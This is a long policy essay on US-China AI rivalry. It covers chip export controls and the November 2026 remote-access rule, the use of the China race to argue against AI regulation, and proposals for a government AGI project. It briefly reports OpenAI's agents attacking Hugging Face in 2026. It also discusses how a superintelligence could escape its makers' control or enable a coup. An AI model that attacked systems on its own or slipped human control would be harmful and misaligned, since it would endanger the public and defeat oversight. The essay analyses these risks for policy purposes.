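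The right policy depends partly on when AI becomes decisive. Someone who expects AGI in two or three years should worry much more about the compute China gains from each sale than about Huawei's market share in 2035. Huang's argument is much stronger if AI is more like an ordinary industry that will develop over decades. Large chip sales and urgent racing are therefore hard to defend together, though American policy has at times included both.

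### Controls on models

The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the most advanced models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It did not cover open-weight models.

The control on model weights never had a real test, because the administration did not enforce the rule that contained it. The control ended when BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A licence requirement could have limited where American companies ran their best models, but it would not have stopped a spy from stealing the weights.

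It also would not have stopped distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Much of the work of preventing distillation falls to the AI companies. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated, and it and OpenAI later made their models harder to distil. These restrictions are difficult to enforce because answers, unlike chips, are not physical objects and can pass through any number of resellers.

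Controls on models should worry China less than controls on chips, because they deny China American help but leave it free to develop AI with its own resources. They may also reduce the risk of misuse by keeping the most dangerous abilities from some people who would do harm with them. But Beijing has not welcomed them. When Washington accused Chinese developers of distillation in September, China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing America of wanting a monopoly.

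### Have the chip controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had less reason to exaggerate than an American official defending the policy, though a founder may also want to emphasize the obstacles he has overcome. The large American advantage in compute that Parrack and IFP describe is consistent with his complaint, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more.

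Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly in their domestic market. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, while foreign suppliers' share falls from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent. That would put the Chinese share in 2025 at 66 per cent, well above the 41 per cent that Chan gave for AI chips, so TrendForce and Chan are probably counting different things.

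Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip market can rise without China making many more chips. Suppose that in 2025 Chinese suppliers sold 66 units and foreign ones 34. If foreign sales then fell to about 17.5 and Chinese sales stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise to 79 per cent, even though the country was getting fewer chips. Chinese output has almost certainly grown, but market share is weak evidence of whether it has grown fast enough to replace the chips lost to the controls. The figures may also miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

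Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would weaken the controls over time, so they leave the most room for caution now. That supports slowing down soon, while America's compute advantage is large. But the same forecast could support racing as fast as possible before the advantage disappears. The controls therefore don't determine which the United States will do, and no official has promised to use the extra time for safety.

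There is little evidence that the controls have made China race towards superintelligence, since Beijing's published plans are still mainly about spreading AI through the economy. The greater danger is that making its own chips will give China the means to race if it later decides to.

### The November rule

On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences to buy advanced chips, as Quartz (2026) reports. That still left the question of renting, since a Chinese company could use chips in somebody else's Malaysian data centre without buying them.

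The rule that BIS announced on 16 November is meant to stop this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre that will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, a small cluster for a frontier developer. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import more than twice that much each year without a licence.

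The rule also covers chips already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need permission if it starts renting its existing chips to Chinese customers. Data centres already selling significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, its supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips for that purpose.

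Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, on a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026).

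IFP estimated that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's compute. If the rule cut off all of them, IFP's other figures imply that the American lead would grow by about 1.3 months, roughly the six weeks for which Anthropic paused pre-training. If China lost its smuggled chips too, the gain would be nearly three months. ChinaTalk's article on remote access claims six months, and the calculation from IFP's figures could well be too low because it treats every chip as equally useful. Losing the large clusters of good chips abroad might delay a flagship model by more than their share of total compute suggests. But some Chinese companies will find other suppliers, which would reduce the gain.

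The rule's legal basis is also doubtful. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to consider renting out computing power a service beyond its authority. BIS had supported a bill to extend that authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS even described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that the government was divided over it. A company planning to slow down for a year could not be sure that the rule would last that long.

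### Three days before Shenzhen

In one week, the United States tried both to deprive China of compute and to get its help in making AI safer. Trump was on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen when his administration announced the rule. It took effect on Thursday 19 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the day the two men met. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* reports that the two governments had planned talks there on safeguards against the misuse of AI.

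China's foreign ministry called the rule a typical example of economic coercion, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The threat is serious because China dominates the supply of rare earths and other minerals that high-tech industries need. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November.

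The summit still went ahead on warm terms, and the Chinese account of it promised more cooperation on AI. In September, the two countries had also agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks while most of the 2022 controls were still in force. Chan told the Korea Times that Beijing had probably grown more comfortable with the existing controls as it became more confident in its own chips. He found it strange that the controls seemed to play so little part in the talks, since Xi had regularly raised them with Biden.

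Controls don't automatically prevent cooperation on safety. New controls may harm it more than old ones, because Beijing has had time to adapt to the old ones and cannot tell where the new ones will stop. Dialogue is also easier than an agreement to slow down. Such an agreement would require China to trust that the United States was not simply trying to get further ahead, which the November rule makes harder to believe.

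The timing could also have been a bargaining tactic, since Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings. If so, China might hope to negotiate the controls' removal. That would make them less provocative but also a poor foundation for a long slowdown, because American laboratories would be relying on a lead that the president might bargain away. Political support for the controls seems to be growing. Huang, the best-known advocate of sales, resigned shortly before the summit during a congressional investigation, though Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War* notes that Nvidia has not linked his departure to the investigation. The Democrats, who will hold majorities in both houses of Congress from January, also want tighter controls, according to CNN.

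## How has competition with China been used against AI regulation?

Politicians and technology companies have often opposed AI regulation by arguing that it would help China. The argument has probably had the most effect on the Trump administration, which has used it to justify leaving safety largely to the companies. It has had less success elsewhere. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, although the ban's supporters had presented it as a way to stay ahead of China. California's governor vetoed the best-known state bill but gave other reasons.

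Technology executives were citing competition with China years before ChatGPT was released. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned them that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

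Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues about how the industry has used the idea of a race. These critics are not neutral either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has close links to Anthropic.

### Self-serving or false?

Many people who warn about China would benefit if officials believed them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, lists investment and permissive regulation among the benefits, and says the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the supposed arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it helps them win the US government's support.

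The policies that companies say are needed to beat China often seem to benefit those same companies, which is reason for suspicion. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia wants to sell China more chips. OpenAI has used China to argue for looser copyright rules, and Meta has used it to argue for fewer restrictions on open models. Any of them could be right, but their agreement that China is a threat does little to support what each one is asking for.

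Opponents who argue that an AI rule would give China the lead need to show that China is close behind, that losing the lead would be serious, and that the rule would slow American laboratories enough to lose it. There is decent evidence that China is close, but opponents often don't show that the rule would slow the laboratories that much.

Trump told CBS in November that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong, because China has binding rules on AI, although they do not limit how capable a model can be.

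### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

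Newsom's veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also rejected the view that California should leave the national security risks of AI to the federal government.

Newsom may not have given all his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, but he had plenty that didn't involve China. Opponents had told him that the bill would hurt start-ups, open-source developers and California's economy, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The contents of the bills explain his decisions better than fear of China does, because DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese competition much more visible by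 the time he signed SB 53, which should have made him more reluctant if that fear had decided the veto.

### The attempt to stop state laws

In January 2025, on his first day in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it proved Trump was right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, so R1 gave Sacks a better justification for a decision his party had already made.

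OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan in March. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document and finds that OpenAI used China to argue for every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and the right to train on copyrighted material. Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July, also favoured data centres and government use of AI, and it discouraged state regulation.

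The overlap is weak evidence that OpenAI persuaded anyone, because other companies and the officials themselves wanted much the same things. Sacks was a technology investor, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, whose founder took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Krishnan did not think AGI was close. For him and Sacks, winning meant getting the world to use American technology, so they could want light regulation without believing in a race to superintelligence.

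*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. It quotes three speakers from a Senate hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

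That month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz championed a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. The Senate removed it on 1 July. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared the ban would weaken her state's protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. A group of Republican governors objected to losing their power to legislate. Cantwell wanted to beat China but still helped lead the campaign against the ban.

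Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that in September, after the defeat, Cruz was still putting victory over China ahead of regulation. After Congress declined to revive the ban that autumn, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his officials thought too burdensome.

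The order describes a race with America's adversaries and presents state regulation as an obstacle to winning it. Trump has repeated this argument so often that it may well have influenced him here. But the order also claims that state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, a complaint unrelated to China, and the industry had been asking for relief for months. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed a safety law for frontier developers later that month.

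### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, reported more than $24 million in 2024. Companies have to disclose the bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not what their lobbyists said. The disclosures therefore show that AI companies were trying harder to influence Washington, but not how often their lobbyists brought up China or whether doing so worked.

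Political committees make their arguments more openly because they want voters to hear them. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched one such committee, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees for state politics. It also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. The project's chief executive argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead.

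Some industry money also goes to supporters of regulation. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Companies can also gain influence without making any argument. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. A politician who already wants to please donors may cite China mainly to give voters a respectable reason for opposing regulation.

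Competition with China seems not to have persuaded most voters to oppose AI regulation. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) cites polls in which about eight in ten Americans worry about the security threats from unchecked AI, and large majorities in both parties want more regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that the argument's usefulness is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The 99 votes in the Senate suggest that she was exaggerating, but they don't show that she was wrong about the argument's appeal.

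### Zuckerberg's month

In June 2026, Trump ordered his administration to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. The administration missed its own 1 August deadline to announce the details, according to The Standard's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). On 10 August, while the details were still unsettled, Zuckerberg published a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

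Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that delayed American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at significant risk, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. He preferred close collaboration between companies and the government to a rigid process with fixed review times. He did not oppose all oversight, and suggested that laboratories give the government unfinished models during training so that its engineers could find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before the finished models were released.

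But a month is only about a seventh of the usual estimate of the American lead. Zuckerberg's stronger argument has little to do with China. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies or governments will control superintelligence, and he argues that restricting what ordinary people can use makes this more likely.

Looser rules would also help Meta, which released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay. The Standard notes that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. But the news site Arab48 reports that Zuckerberg opposed restricting access to foreign open models, even though restrictions would have removed some of Meta's cheapest competitors from the American market.

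Meta got some of what it wanted. Arab48 cites two people who said the administration had told developers in August that open-weight models would be exempt from the voluntary tests. Arab48's article appeared on the same day as the essay, so the essay can't have caused the decision, though Meta may have lobbied for it privately. The exemption is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Helping American open models compete with Chinese ones is a more plausible motive. This may be one of the clearer cases in which competition with China changed a rule, but Arab48 doesn't give the administration's reasons.

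Fear of AI itself can also lead the same officials to support oversight. The Standard reports that Trump had ordered the voluntary review under pressure over the new abilities of advanced models.

### September 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, and Amodei published his essay on pacing three days later. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported California's SB 813, a proposal for independent safety checks on AI. These actions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry talks about China only to escape regulation.

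Support for a single national law may be consistent with self-interest, because such a law could replace the state laws that OpenAI had asked to be spared in 2025, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. As with the warnings about China, possible self-interest is a reason to examine the proposals closely, not to reject them.

Republican leaders cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Johnson, the House speaker, told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later he said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).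 Johnson had some basis for raising a moratorium, since Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that month. But his objection to a moratorium does not address the national rules OpenAI wanted or the slower pace Amodei wanted.

In a phone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" and said critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, possibly including China. Supporters of regulation had faced a similar accusation that spring, when Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and the head of the American Edge Project said American lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such accusations discourage cooperation without addressing whether a rule is sensible. They can also weaken the position of people in China who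 want similar rules. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant complain that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

The result was close to what Johnson had suggested. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

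Competition with China plausibly helped keep the accord voluntary, because throughout that month Trump cited it as his main reason for resisting regulation. But he had other reasons to prefer a voluntary deal. He had favoured self-regulation from the start, and a law would have had to pass Congress only weeks before an election. The accord also counts against the view that AI companies simply get what they ask for, since OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules.

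Trump softened his position after the Republicans lost the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. He objected only to rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

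The two statements are compatible if Trump would accept modest American rules but no international ones. The first statement is a real concession, since in September Johnson had treated almost any regulation as helping China, even if the election explains the concession better than any new evidence about AI. If Trump objects only to rules that would leave the country far behind, supporters of a particular rule can try to show him that it would set the country back only a few weeks.

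## Should a government run a Manhattan Project to reach AGI first?

A government project could stop American laboratories from racing each other and make advanced AI harder to steal. Both are good reasons for public control. Beating China to AGI is a weaker reason, because the attempt would encourage China to start its own project or sabotage the American one. As of late 2026, the United States had no such project, although officials had compared several other things to the Manhattan Project.

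### The proposals

In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily rather than be seized, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He also expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where the government would vet them, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave.

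Aschenbrenner says his case for a government project is mainly a prediction, since he can't imagine a government leaving superintelligence to a start-up. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about investment and military importance plausible but denies that a government takeover must follow. Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change minds in Washington. Something close to that happened in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Washington responded with a voluntary accord. This is some evidence against his prediction, though it still has until 2028 to come true.

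Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

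It listed two specific steps. Congress would authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Neither step concerns safety, and the recommendation gives no budget.

All 12 commissioners approved the report. But Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* notes that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear in only one passage of the report's 800 pages, and suggests that someone may have inserted it. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that the Commission had studied the idea closely. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He was also an adviser to the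 chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government.

### What could a project build?

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what the United States could do if it pooled private companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP as it did on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

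They concluded that a project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed, and 500 times as many as the largest run known in mid-2025. They made the estimate in two ways:

- Three years of spending at the Apollo level would buy enough chips for about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.
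- Nvidia's sales trend implied that the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same time.

The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could supply that much power, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The Defense Production Act would let the project get equipment ahead of other buyers and requisition power from nearby plants. Other obstacles are harder to remove with money or law. Developers have to run a series of smaller experiments before a huge training run, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. The 2027 date also depended on spending starting in 2025.

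Private companies have since weakened the financial case for a project. The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 is more than two and a half times the Apollo figure. On average, each company would spend more that year than the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost in today's terms. But much of that money pays for ordinary cloud services, and no single laboratory can use all the chips. A government could pool them, which Berg and Ho estimate would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

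China could respond by pooling its own chips. If both countries pooled their compute to a similar degree, both would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and the American advantage would stay about the same.

### Security, accountability and rivalry

The strongest argument for a project is that private companies cannot protect what they are building. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders can't check this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the companies' security as low, which makes the claim plausible. Aschenbrenner thinks no company could withstand an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence, and only the government could provide the necessary vetting, counter-espionage and physical protection of data centres.

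The government could offer much of that help without merging the laboratories. A merger would also put all their secrets in one place, and any spies already working at the laboratories might join the merged project.

Aschenbrenner's second argument is that the government, rather than a chief executive, should command superintelligence. He compares letting a chief executive do so to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He would require the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, partly because the original Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice-president.

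But nuclear weapons are an awkward model for sharing power. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that members of Congress have proposed limiting that authority. She sees a similar danger in the heads of AI companies deciding by themselves what to release. Giving that decision to a president would make it more democratic, since voters choose the president, but one person might still make it.

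The third argument is that one project would end the race between American laboratories. Aschenbrenner notes that separate companies would have to coordinate before any of them could safely use part of the American lead for safety work, while a single project could just decide to. If pooling gave the project four times the compute of the largest laboratory, it could devote three-quarters to safety and security and still do as much other research as that laboratory does now. Armstrong and colleagues' model also suggests that merging teams reduces the danger.

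Regulation could slow all the companies equally without merging them, but Aschenbrenner fears the regulatory process would take too long. He thinks that during an intelligence explosion, someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests gave ambiguous results, just as spies report that China has stolen the current model. He is confident that a government project would handle this better than start-ups, but not that it would handle it well. A project that Congress created to win a race would also be under pressure to ignore the tests.

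### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the reasons for racing to ASI. They conclude that if those reasons are right, racing is extremely dangerous.

The argument for racing depends on the assumption that ASI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a sudden leap in capability, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. Another assumption is that governments understand what ASI could do and care above all about their own survival.

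The first danger is a preventive war, since a government like that would regard a rival's ASI project as a threat to its existence. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against American data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who were behind in the race regularly resorted to military conflict.

They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this, and find a problem with each:

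- China might not realise how important ASI is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size would be hard to conceal, because others could observe its construction, its electricity use and the movements of its researchers.
- China might expect to win and therefore hold its fire. But the race would then be so close that the United States would have no spare lead to use for safety.

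Better security would not help much, because if China could not keep pace by stealing the project's work, it would have more reason to attack. Putting the work at one guarded site would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

The second danger is losing control of the ASI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that if the assumptions behind racing are true, it is more likely and would be worse. An AI that could defeat any army would be an existential threat to its makers if they lost control of it. And if its abilities grew fast enough to leave every rival behind, they would probably also outgrow the methods for controlling it.

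The third danger remains even if the war is avoided and the ASI is obedient. The few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out how to build such a system takes time and public debate, and a rushed, secret project would allow little of either.

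Katzke and Futerman also show how a government might knowingly take the risk. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, which they think would be just as disastrous. They will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. But if an agreement could lower the Chinese risk to 5 per cent, they would do better to hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma and favour a treaty that covers only ASI projects, which they think would be easier to distinguish from civilian AI than most military uses are.

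The argument works best against someone who is certain that ASI would be decisive, and few people are. An American official who puts the chance at 30 per cent might want a project as insurance, while an equally uncertain Chinese official might not think the project worth a war. If the United States expected China to take ASI seriously later, it might also have a reason to race before then.

The historical record on preventive attacks against nuclear powers is somewhat reassuring. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The danger of concentrated power does not depend on China, and it would also exist if a private company built ASI first.

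### How rivals might respond

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar objection in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to take countermeasures, and argue that advocates of an American project assume those rivals will accept lasting domination, or the risk that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, without trying to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman see this danger as a reason to negotiate, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter one another by threatening sabotage.

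A private company on the verge of superintelligence would also alarm China, so keeping the government out would not remove the risk. But a national project to win the race would make American intentions much harder to deny, because Congress would have written the goal into law. Chinese officials would not have to work out whether a company's ambitions were government policy. Beijing is probably not racing to superintelligence now, and an American project could do more than anything else to change that.

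### A joint project

Some people propose that several countries build advanced AI together. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to share one project under American leadership. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it on anyone without each other's consent.

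Allies would strengthen the project and might restrain its leaders, but an alliance that excluded China would not reassure Beijing. The original Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent for allies, because Congress cut Britain off from most American atomic secrets in 1946.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a broader proposal in 2023, for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. If China and the United States both joined, neither would have to fear losing the race to the other. They would still have to agree on who ran the consortium and what it could build, and each would need to be sure that the other had no secret project. A single global developer would also concentrate power even more than a national one.

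In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed. A country ahead in AI could easily get into the same argument with its rival over who must give something up first. The argument would probably be easier to settle before either country had built AGI, when there would be less to give up.

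### The original Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, and Albert Einstein signed it. The government was slow to act. Situational Awareness recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and that the full effort did not start until December 1941.

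In late 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because his reason for joining no longer applied, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The United States dropped its bombs on Japan, although Japanese nuclear research had never been the reason for hurrying.

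The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable, since nobody could have known in 1941 that it would fail. When the news came that it had failed, the United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent most of the money. But the project also had more than 100,000 workers and new purposes by then, so the news did little to slow it. An AGI project might be just as hard to stop if China turned out not to be racing, and the evidence that China is racing today is weaker than the evidence about Germany was then.

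Building the atomic bomb first also gave the United States less power than people who hope for a decisive advantage from AGI might expect. It was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or from building its own bomb, partly with secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner could answer that the first bombs were few and could only destroy things, while superintelligence would be useful for almost everything.

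The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Some of the bomb's makers worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and they were right.

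### What the government is actually doing

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the government programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. It connects AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories to speed up scientific research. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that the programme aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, quantum computing and new materials. Universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead 19.

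The federal government has committed more than $5 billion to the mission, about 4 per cent of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today. It does not merge any AI companies or try to build AGI, but it might speed up AI indirectly, for instance through better materials for chips.

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that coordinates policy, not a project to build AGI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* says it will not act as a research laboratory. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, five days after ordering federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator.

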